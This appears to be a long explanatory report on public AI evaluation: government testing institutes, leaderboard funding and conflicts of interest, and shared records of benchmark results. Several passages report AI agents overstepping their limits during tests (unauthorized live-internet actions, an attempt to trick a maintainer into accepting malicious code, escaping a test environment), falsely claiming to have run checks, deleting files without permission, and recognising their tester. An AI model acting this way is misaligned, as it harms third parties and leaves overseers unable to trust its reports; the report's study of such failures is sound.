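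CAISI's work on DeepSeek's V4 Pro suggests that results are harder to reproduce for agents than for simple questions. CAISI matched DeepSeek's result on GPQA, a multiple-choice test. On SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent repairs software over many steps, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in system prompts, agent scaffolds and token budgets. Agreeing to run the same benchmark is therefore enough for simple questions, but to test agents, institutes also need to share the scaffold and token budget.

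### Other public platforms

Some governments supply testing software instead of grading AI systems themselves. Singapore's AI Verify, introduced in 2022, helps companies check ordinary prediction systems for qualities such as fairness and robustness. Project Moonshot, from 2024, helps them test language models, with benchmarks and tools for simulating attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute offers an open evaluation tool based on its own safety guidelines. All three let a company test its own product in private, which helps careful developers but doesn't show the public which ones are careless.

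NIST's Dioptra software measures how well machine-learning models withstand attacks, such as tampering with their training data. The agency's January 2026 guidance on automated benchmarks covers the choices in running a test and reporting its results. By late 2026 it was seeking comments on a draft about measuring *uplift*, the extra ability a person gets from using AI. NIST's July testing programme uses unseen data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

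China's two best-known platforms come from state-backed laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs FlagEval, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which combines an open harness with leaderboards. Both laboratories also develop models, so they have a conflict of interest that CAISI and AISI lack. Outsiders can at least rerun OpenCompass's public tests with its code, which they can't do with PortBench.

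### Agents that acted outside their tests

In 2026 some agents did real damage, or tried to, during evaluations. One of the incidents happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

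Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had given these agents internet access on purpose, so they had not escaped. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety filters, and some of its instructions contained mistakes. It had no system designed to watch the test in real time and discovered the problem through unusual network traffic. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

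The companies' incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, while Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees one common failure: "You just don't test without monitoring."

Experts disagree about how much to blame the models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that a system told to hack will hack, and that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks it is serious that agents from several developers chose unauthorized methods. Mitchell's explanation fits the loose instructions and the open network, but it fits less well with runs in which agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task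 as intended.

OpenAI replied, correctly, that AISI's conditions did not reflect ordinary use, but AISI removes safeguards to find out what happens without them. The stronger criticism is that a government tester exposed members of the public to a risk they hadn't agreed to. AISI disclosed the incident and described changes to its security in October, along with work still to do. By November NIST's center had published its own guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

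By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which could mean it doesn't cover tests of unreleased models.

Test environments can also reveal who is running the test, and a model that recognizes its tester might behave better than it would with a customer. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and found that, despite AISI's precautions, the agent could name the institute and work out who was operating it.

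### Dependence on ministers and on companies

AISI and CAISI don't depend on fees from the companies they test, which gives them an advantage over MLCommons and over Epoch AI's original arrangement with OpenAI. But they still need the companies' cooperation, and a developer could respond to a harsh AISI report by refusing early access to its next model. No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a report for this reason, and it has published unflattering reports that name Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Still, outsiders can't see the reports it doesn't publish, so a legal right to test would make its independence more convincing.

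Political control has caused more visible damage, especially in the US. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

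Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the closer connection to bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. They may be right about the influence, but CAISI had already lost a director and its freedom to publish because of White House decisions, so its independence would probably suffer further. AISI is also close to ministers, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. It has kept publishing, but its agreements with companies describe no law that guarantees a future minister will let it continue.

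American proposals would address only part of this. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and set up a licensing system for private auditors. Large developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

In October Politico published a draft bill from Anthropic that would not require evaluators to have a license and would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring outside testing, stationing evaluators inside AI laboratories and letting the government block risky training. The November plan is considerably stronger, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules Congress writes for evaluators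 of its models.

Licensing would keep out auditors who approve anything for a fee, but it would also let officials exclude auditors whose findings they disliked. If CAISI did the licensing, this danger would be serious as long as the White House can replace its director within days. A larger budget would do less for CAISI's credibility than a fixed term for the director, a legal right to test models before release and a duty to publish unclassified results on both American and foreign models.

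## 2025 and 2026: Who pays for public evaluation

The British government pays for AISI's tests, with a budget of about £66 million in 2025/26. Most other evaluators need donors, customers or free computing. Their tests take far more computing than they did when benchmarks were sets of multiple-choice questions. Some evaluators now earn money from the companies they rank.

### What it costs to test an agent

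The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, runs agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service tasks. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per attempt, but the cost of testing one agent varies enormously:

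| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode | 338 scientific programming problems | $0.12 to $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that require research and several tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

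PaperBench is expensive to run because the agent has to rebuild each paper's experiments from scratch. Using OpenAI's o1 as the agent costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. A second model grades the work against thousands of criteria, which adds $1,320. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, also released a version that skips running the code, because many groups couldn't afford the full one.

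Much of the variation comes from the models' prices. Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash costs $0.10. The agent scaffold also affects the cost. One study cited by Hugging Face found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. Arena tested 21 combinations of models and coding scaffolds in September 2026 and found that the scaffold could change the cost a lot even when success rates were similar.

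Spending more to run an agent doesn't reliably produce a better result. On a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. The two-point difference could easily be chance, but the ninefold difference in cost matters to anyone who pays for the agent. Most leaderboards don't show cost, so a developer can climb them by spending more on each task.

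#### Paying for the same test eight times

A single run is also weak evidence of whether an agent is dependable, which a company needs to know before letting it issue refunds. Hugging Face describes an agent that solved 60% of tasks in one run of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, but only 25% when it had to solve the same task in all of eight runs. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, the second figure would be 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. The agent must therefore have solved about a quarter of the tasks almost every time, while the other 35 points of its score came from tasks it solved only sometimes.

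Running every evaluation eight times would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. The repeated runs would measure consistency well, but they can't make up for a small number of tasks. If an agent solved half of 50 software repair tasks, its score would still have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

HELM's users could cut computation by a factor of up to 200 and get nearly the same ranking. Nobody has found a comparable reduction for agents. The best method Hugging Face reports, keeping only tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70%, cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

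People also have to read the logs to find problems that more computing doesn't fix. About 40% of HAL's runs on two benchmarks had errors in the test environment. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, and in December 2025 HAL had to remove a scaffold that leaked test data.

#### New models every week

Models also change quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, after only seven days (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days*, 2026). An academic group that took two weeks to test GPT-6 Sol would have published results for a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

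The same release shows how quickly prices fall. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task on the firm's main index, compared with $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it scored only one point below GPT-6 Astra, which cost $3.26. But a leaderboard that excluded the most expensive models would omit some that people most want to compare. Reasoning adds to the cost because evaluators pay for every token a model writes while it thinks. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that o1 produced more than 44 million tokens on seven popular benchmarks, which would have cost about $2,600 at the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for its output.

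By April 2026 HAL had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. HELM stopped adding models in June, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had depended on Hugging Face's idle machines, was already closed. These projects had other reasons to stop, but all three gave away evaluations that had become expensive to produce, while Arena found a way to charge for them.

### Arena becomes a business

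The Berkeley researchers behind Chatbot Arena announced in 2025 that they were starting a company. LMArena wrote that they hadn't "fully worked out the business model" but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation to speed up development. Investors put in $100 million that May, before the company had a product to sell.

LMArena launched its AI Evaluations product in September 2025. Developers and other businesses can buy detailed analyses of how the site's visitors respond to a model, with guaranteed delivery times and samples of the feedback to check the results against (LMArena). The public ranking, the battles between models and access to the chatbots remain free.

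Arena's annualized revenue grew from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June. The company raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led that round. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

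The $100 million is an annualized figure, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year. Arena's chief executive has acknowledged that the income depends on consumption and isn't recurring (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). A developer that has no new model to test, or is annoyed about its rank, can buy less, so customers have more influence than they would under long contracts.

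Sacra's investor research report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* says that developers pay Arena based on how many battles, votes and prompts they use. Arena's visitors vote without pay, though they get free use of expensive models in return. Few of them probably think of themselves as working for a company worth $3.1 billion. Mercor, which supplies experts to grade AI answers, charges developers $60 to $200 an hour for each doctor, lawyer or other specialist.

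Sacra compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences and sells the figures to the industry. Broadcasters want high figures, while advertisers pay by audience size and don't want inflated ones, so Nielsen has customers on each side who will complain if the figures favor the other. Arena also sells to both model developers and businesses choosing between models. But if most of its revenue comes from developers, the customers who would lose from inflated scores have much less commercial influence.

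### Can Arena be neutral toward its customers?

The companies that Arena ranks pay it, so it isn't independent in the sense used here. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, nevertheless calls it "free and independent" in his letter to users, *$100M in eight months*. Arena has a better case for calling itself neutral.

When LMArena launched its paid service, it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to keep a sizable share of its testing for public models and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and makers of open-weight models. LMArena couldn't easily sell a customer a higher score, because the ranking formula is public and voters don't know which models they are judging. Developers pay for the votes because people trust the ranking, so a single proven case of selling places could destroy the business.

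This argument applies much better to the scores than to the rules around them. Arena decides which models get extra battles, which ones it retires and which corrections apply by default. Each choice can help one group of developers, and Arena can defend most of these choices on technical grounds.

Private testing is the clearest example. In 2025, critics asked Arena to cap the number of unreleased variants a developer may test. If developers pay by volume, Arena earns far more from a company that tests 27 variants than from a company that tests one, so a cap would cost Arena money. Revenue can't explain how the practice started, since Arena allowed it before it had anything to sell, but it does give Arena a reason to keep it.

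Customers can also gain an advantage without any favoritism in the scoring, because they learn what voters like. Arena's own research is good evidence of how much this helps. In October 2026 it reported that it had trained image models partly on 5 million of its users' votes, which raised FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight model, to second place on Arena's live image ranking. The experiment also used written criteria for good images, so the votes weren't the only cause of the improvement, and users do benefit from better images. Still, a developer that can buy a lot of feedback from Arena's voters has a better chance of pleasing them than a university team that can't.

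Two of Arena's investors also have stakes in developers it ranks. Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed led the October round together. Khosla was an early backer of OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a 2025 funding round for Anthropic. Their stakes in rival developers may partly offset each other, and both firms would lose if Arena's reputation suffered. But readers of the ranking should know about these stakes, and about which developers are paying customers. Marking each customer's models would be enough, and wouldn't reveal any confidential results.

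Like Arena, Design Arena offers its public site for free and sells private evaluations to developers, including tests timed for the day of a model's release. It is a separate company whose users compare AI-made designs. Sacra estimates its annualized revenue at about $60 million in July 2026, most of it from a small number of customers. If five developers each provided a fifth of that revenue, losing one would cost the company about $12 million a year.

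### The Alignment Index

In October 2026 Arena moved from measuring users' preferences to measuring models' conduct. Its Alignment Index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own work. It measures failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and claims to have finished work that the agent didn't do. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations did better than older ones. Arena still found that some leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

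The sessions come from Agent Mode, which lets visitors give models longer tasks. Arena counted 160,480 of these tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images or video. These sessions have an advantage over artificial tests because a model is less likely to identify a task as a test, and nobody has to invent realistic mistakes for it to make.

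Natural use has a drawback too, which is that serious failures are rare. With 90,000 sessions and 27 models, each model has about 3,300 sessions on average. That is enough to measure a common failure. If an agent claims false checks in 1% of its sessions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%. But if it does something disastrous once in 10,000 sessions, the sample has a 72% chance of containing no such case, and the agent would look as safe as one that never does it. A company running a million sessions a month would have about 100 of these disasters each month. The index can therefore compare everyday reliability, but only deliberate tests of dangerous situations can reveal much about rare disasters.

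Somebody also has to decide whether an action was unauthorized. Arena uses a language model to judge command-line errors, a related measure on the agent leaderboard. A week before it released the index, Arena published a study that found AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Spotting a deleted file leaves less room for taste than choosing a preferred answer, but it would still be sensible to use judges from several developers and to check a sample of each model's sessions by hand.

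#### What outsiders can check

Arena publishes more than most commercial evaluators. Its ranking software has been open since December 2025, and in April 2026 it released the full history of its leaderboards, which covers almost three years and hundreds of models. Anyone can use that history to see when a model's score changed, but they can't check whether the score was right, because Arena releases only a fraction of the votes behind it.

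The public changelog helps with the rest. On 30 September 2026, LMArena changed its measure of how well agents respond to correction. The old version counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user complained, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none earned no credit. Twelve days later, LMArena fixed the same kind of flaw in its measure of command-line errors, which had ignored sessions without errors.

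Both repairs make sense, and Arena deserves credit for explaining them. Many models moved in the ranking after the second change, which shows how much a ranking can depend on a definition. Arena noted that the first change would recognize a strength of the newest leading models, whose developers also have the most to spend. That doesn't make the change wrong, but outsiders have more reason to want the old and new scores side by side when an evaluator sells to the developers who benefit. Arena said it would add the recalculated scores to its public datasets.

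Some of the independent scrutiny may now depend on Arena as well, because it has funded outside academic research on evaluation since February 2026. This could produce good work that nobody else would pay for, but another critical study of Arena like "The Leaderboard Illusion" should ideally have a different sponsor.

### Paid voters, part-owners and donors

Yupp tried to build a similar business by rewarding users for comparing answers. They earned credits, some of which they could turn into cash. Yupp launched in 2025 with $33 million from investors and closed in March 2026, while Arena, which didn't pay its voters, was growing rapidly. One failure doesn't prove that paying voters can't work, but each vote costs money, and people who vote for money have a reason to click quickly without reading.

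Scale AI has the clearest conflict of interest. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025, and Scale AI's chief executive left to run Meta's AI work. Scale AI's leaderboards compare models from Meta's competitors and have included Meta's own. An evaluator almost half owned by a developer is not independent by the definition used here, whatever its staff do. The ownership is not evidence that anyone changed a score, but the prompts are secret, so outsiders can't inspect them and have to trust an evaluator whose ownership gives them a reason for doubt.

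Artificial Analysis discloses more about its methods. The firm publishes its main rankings for free and sells subscriptions and private benchmarking, including to AI companies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes its prompt templates, the patterns it uses to extract answers and the instructions for the models that check them. By late 2026 its main index combined nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and the firm had moved GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro to a list of older evaluations. The firm also reports what each model costs per task, which makes it harder for a developer to use extra computing to get a high rank without revealing the expense.

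Artificial Analysis still chooses those nine tests itself, and a different nine could produce a different leader. The firm also has outside investors, including Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* discloses his stake alongside the firm's figures, which is a small example of good practice.

Gray Swan sells security testing to AI developers and publishes a tracker of its own safety tests. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Kolter's expertise in attacks on AI systems is a good reason for both roles, but holding both means that a company with a personal link to OpenAI's leadership is ranking OpenAI's models. The safest arrangement would be for Gray Swan to keep Kolter out of decisions about the tracker and say so next to the results.

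#### Grants and free access

METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, because no developer can threaten to cancel a contract. However, METR has accepted free model access and computing credits, as have HELM's team and Epoch AI.

One run on GAIA can cost $2,829, and a careful study needs many runs, so free access can be worth more to a small evaluator than a modest grant. Early access is worth even more because money can't buy it. A developer that dislikes its results can withdraw free or early access, as it can with HELM's credits.

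Donors have preferences too. Many fund AI evaluation because they worry about dangerous AI, so an evaluator that needs their support has some incentive to find alarming results. As with corporate money, the best protection is open methods and logs that skeptics can examine. Donations are also limited. Hugging Face warns that evaluation could become concentrated in the companies that build the models unless someone subsidizes outsiders, but few foundations will want to pay for the same $320,000 study for every new model.

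### Proposed safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Epoch AI adopted it after the dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. It works best when it covers credits, early access and investors' holdings as well as cash. But it doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and a reader who learns that every large developer pays Arena still can't tell how much to discount each score.

Agreeing before the test to publish the result is more effective. An evaluator whose contract requires publication can't withhold a bad result, and the developer can't make future work conditional on keeping it private. Arena has adopted this rule for public models but still lets developers withdraw unreleased ones. The exception has some justification, since companies would test less if every failed experiment became public, but it covers the tests that developers have the most reason to hide.

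A pooled fund would break the link between a developer's money and its own score, because several companies would pay into it and someone else would choose the evaluator. Running each of HAL's tests eight times would cost $320,000, or $64,000 apiece if five developers shared the bill. That share is trivial for a company that trains leading models, and Arena's revenue would cover the full amount in little more than a day. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up in 2023 with over $10 million, already pools money, but it gives grants for safety research and doesn't maintain a public ranking. A pool would also leave one conflict of interest in place, because all the contributors would benefit from tests that make the industry look good.

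Evaluators have also begun to write common rules. In late 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research groups that includes METR and Transluce, introduced AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency when an outside group tests a model. Such a standard is most useful in negotiations. A small evaluator that asks for the right to publish can point to a rule its peers also follow, so a developer can't easily replace it with a more obliging evaluator. But the groups most willing to sign already avoid developers' money. The standard would change much more if commercial leaderboards had to meet it before developers could quote the leaderboards' scores in advertisements.

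## 2026: From central leaderboards to shared records of results

Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest can publish a score that nobody else can explain. GPT-5's published scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, range from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. That is a difference of 71 problems, far too many for chance. Reuel and colleagues, who found the discrepancy, think differences in set-up probably caused it, but don't identify which ones. One organization may have allowed the model more reasoning, for example, or used an answer checker that rejected correct answers. Readers usually can't find out, because 202 of the 213 GPT-5 results that Reuel and colleagues collected were reported without the temperature, the maximum output length, or both.

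A model's score sometimes depends on which company runs it. Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through different companies' servers. It scored around 80% on some and below 40% on others, according to The Decoder. Some servers returned empty or unfinished answers, and others rejected requests. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked the answers wrong, which it doesn't normally do for the scores on its own site. The low scores therefore reflect the service more than the model. Changing the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss had a much smaller effect, with scores ranging only from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise.

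Two projects that started in February 2026 try to make such differences visible by collecting results from many evaluators, along with the details of each test.

### Community Evals

Hugging Face had tested thousands of models for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025. For its new system, described in Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), other people run the tests:

1. The maintainers of a benchmark add a specification file to the page that hosts its questions. In Inspect's format, this file defines the prompt, the solver and the scorer. The file for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, even names the model that grades the answers, OpenAI's o3-mini.
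2. Somebody runs the test and writes the score into a small file stored with the model.
3. The model's owner can add this file directly. Anyone else can propose it, and the score appears with a "community" label without waiting for the owner's approval.
4. Hugging Face's website gathers the scores for each benchmark and ranks the models.

The score file must identify the benchmark and task and give the score. The date, notes on the set-up and a link to the logs are optional, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*. A valid entry can therefore consist of "GPQA Diamond, 0.412", which gives readers no more information than an ordinary leaderboard does.

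Some scores carry a "verified" badge, which requires a valid digital token showing that the evaluation ran with Inspect on HF Jobs, Hugging Face's paid computing service. The badge is good evidence that someone ran the test, but it doesn't prove that a second person repeated it, that the submitted run was the only one, or that the model hadn't trained on the questions. At launch, Hugging Face overstated what the badge shows by writing that badges "prove that the results can be reproduced", and its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* still describes the corresponding field as independent verification.

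Benchmark maintainers can now choose test software other than Inspect. Since the badge still requires Inspect, results for those benchmarks apparently can't earn it.

Hugging Face planned to begin with four benchmarks. By March 2026 there were 11, according to *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026*, a page by OpenEvals, the company's evaluation team. Each entry in the rankings shows whether it is verified, but Hugging Face's documentation does not give the total number of verified entries.

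The system is also less decentralized than Hugging Face suggests, because its staff must approve every benchmark. In *New Benchmark Dataset*, a Hugging Face forum thread for requests, a staff member told one applicant that the team was limiting the number of benchmarks for now so it could develop the existing ones. Another applicant, who had written a test of Taiwanese law, pointed out that the list had no legal benchmark and nothing in Traditional Chinese. A short list makes sense at first, since a ranking with three models is of little use, but it means Hugging Face decides which subjects and languages the list covers.

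A model's owner can remove a community score by closing the proposal, and a benchmark's maintainers can hide a model they have doubts about. Both powers help deal with mistakes and vandalism, but the owner also has the most to gain from removing an accurate, unflattering score. It would be better to leave a disputed score in place and publish the owner's objection next to it.

### Every Eval Ever

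The second project keeps disputed results. Every Eval Ever is a common record format and public database from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, IBM, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and elsewhere. It grew out of a 2024 workshop, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, divide each record into five blocks:

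| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, and whether the contributor ran it or copied the result from a paper or leaderboard |
| Model | The model's name and the company or software that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, number of samples and similar choices |
| Results | The score, what it measures, its range, whether higher is better, and any error estimate |
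| Items (optional) | Each prompt, output, correct answer and score |

The results block prevents some basic mistakes in reading scores. A score of 0.31 may be good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on the same standard text is 5.47 when measured per token and 8.79 when measured per word.

Few evaluators would fill in all this by hand, so the coalition wrote converters that translate the output of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect. Other programs import public leaderboards. Contributors can leave fields blank, and the database shows the gaps. According to the EvalEval Coalition, contributors can also send a result to Community Evals, where the score links back to the full record.

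By May 2026 the database had about 230,000 results for more than 22,000 models. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and most of these have few details. About 99% of all results don't identify the company that ran the model, a detail that mattered a lot for GLM-4.6.

#### What the individual answers reveal

Batzner and colleagues show the value of item-level data by rerunning 14 of HELM's tests on three older models and comparing the answers with HELM's published ones. For the Entity-Matching test, both versions had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but every question was different. A newer version of pandas, a program for handling data, had put the rows in a different order before HELM drew its random sample.

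On a reasoning test, HELM's stored answers from the model Pythia-6.9B were all empty. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer, so every answer scored zero. In the rerun, the model produced text and got some answers right. Anyone who saw only the two average scores might have attributed the difference to chance.

The record in the common format showed that the answers were empty, but Batzner and colleagues had to look through HELM's own files to learn about the line breaks. They also found that the official run had probably used a hosting company's servers, while they had run the model themselves. Evaluators should therefore keep their original logs even after converting them.

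### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on top of this database to help people interpret the scores. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation and interviewed 12 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to find out what readers need. Their software splits each record into individual scores and matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then adds a benchmark description that a language model compiled from papers and data pages.

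Each card shows whether the record includes the settings needed to rerun the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources agree. A summary version gives the same information in plain language for officials and other nontechnical readers. The cards give no overall grade, which is wise because a weak test can have excellent documentation.

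In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues examined 101,955 results on 635 benchmarks. The maximum output length was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. For agent tests, the records never included the plan or the limits. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported a result, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of them.

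These figures partly overstate the problem. A setting can be missing from the database because the import program didn't collect it, even though the evaluator published it. Other settings are missing because they didn't apply to the test. The database includes about 27,000 results from Hugging Face, apparently from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and temperature and output length have no meaning for that leaderboard's probability-scored questions. But the check is also too lenient in one respect, because an ordinary test can pass without a record of its prompt.

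When several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the gaps on small tests could be due to chance. In a check, the software also matched benchmark names correctly only 77.4% of the time, so some apparent disagreements may come from comparing scores on different tests.

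As one example, Reuel and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. This comparison is doubtful because Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and Hugging Face's leaderboard adjusted its scores for guessing, so the two figures may describe different models on different scales.

### What a record of an agent test needs

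Agent tests need longer records than question-and-answer tests. To make sense of a score, a reader needs at least:

- **The scaffold**, with its version and instructions.
- **The tools**, including any access to the internet.
- **The budget** for tokens, time and money.
- **The number of attempts** at each task, and how the evaluator combined them.
- **The sandbox**, with its software version, memory limits and any tasks that failed to run.

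The sandbox's resource limits can affect results, but they are easy to overlook. Anthropic ran the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource limits. Under the strictest, a brief spike in memory use could shut down an agent that would otherwise have succeeded. Evaluators also don't always run every task. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties.

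The scaffold often has the largest effect. These results come from Batzner and colleagues and from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*:

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% (CORE-Agent) | 77.8% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) |
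| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | 36.6% (Cocoa Agent) | 45.1% (Codex) |

On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, Opus 4.5 scored almost 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent and cost about half as much to run. The older Opus 4.1 scored 9 points lower with Claude Code. The test has only 45 tasks, so the 9-point difference could be chance, but the 36-point difference could not. A buyer who saw only the CORE-Agent results would think Opus 4.1 was the better model.

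Large changes in score don't always reorder a whole ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026) measured how similar the rankings of models were under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on a web-browsing test. A value near zero means that a ranking from one scaffold is almost no help in predicting the ranking from another. The web-browsing estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from near zero to 0.58.

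Small studies can exaggerate the scaffold's effect on scores. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench by 27 percentage points. That was a difference of only four tasks out of 15, and noise between runs could account for about two of those four.

Zhang and colleagues, who call the scaffold a "harness", go further and argue that it often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models using the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of one another, while a change of scaffold raised one of them by 9.5 points. The claim covers only models of similar ability, whose scores would be expected to be close. But rankings should disclose their scaffolds even if the claim is set aside, because a difference in scaffolds can be larger than the gap between the models being ranked.

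They propose that evaluators either use one scaffold for every model or test each model with several. A single scaffold is cheaper but may suit some models better than others. Epoch AI recommends a simple standard scaffold for comparing models, and products such as Claude Code for finding out how much a model can do. Every Eval Ever already has fields for the tools, limits and sandbox settings, so the format is not to blame for the empty fields that Reuel and colleagues found.

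### Records without a referee

Open records can replace a central leaderboard for publishing results, but not for testing models. Their advantage over a single tester is that a fault like the one in the Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics scoring is more likely to show up as a disagreement between results.

Every Eval Ever does not "arbitrate" between two valid runs. If a developer complains that a leaderboard used outdated software, it keeps the original record, marks it as disputed and invites the developer to submit a new one. This is the right policy for an archive, but a company choosing a model still has to decide for itself which result to believe or pay someone to rerun the test.

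Rerunning simple tests would be affordable. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing their whole database would cost up to about $370,000, or $1.60 per result. The estimate assumes 20 tokens of output per question, while reasoning models often produce thousands. Even if the true cost were 100 times higher, one new run for each of the 94 disagreements that Reuel and colleagues found would cost only about $15,000. However, a single run of an agent test can cost thousands of dollars. Neither project has announced a fund for reruns, and under Community Evals the tester pays for computing that Hugging Face used to provide for free.

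Records alone can't stop selective submission either, since every score a developer submits can be accurate and verified while others are left out. A public plan written before the test would reveal which scores are missing. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

Closed models remain the largest gap. Community Evals stores scores with downloadable models, so its combined leaderboard leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every Eval Ever includes closed models, but a record of a score doesn't give outsiders access to the model. Outsiders need either an agreement with the developer or a legal right to test it.
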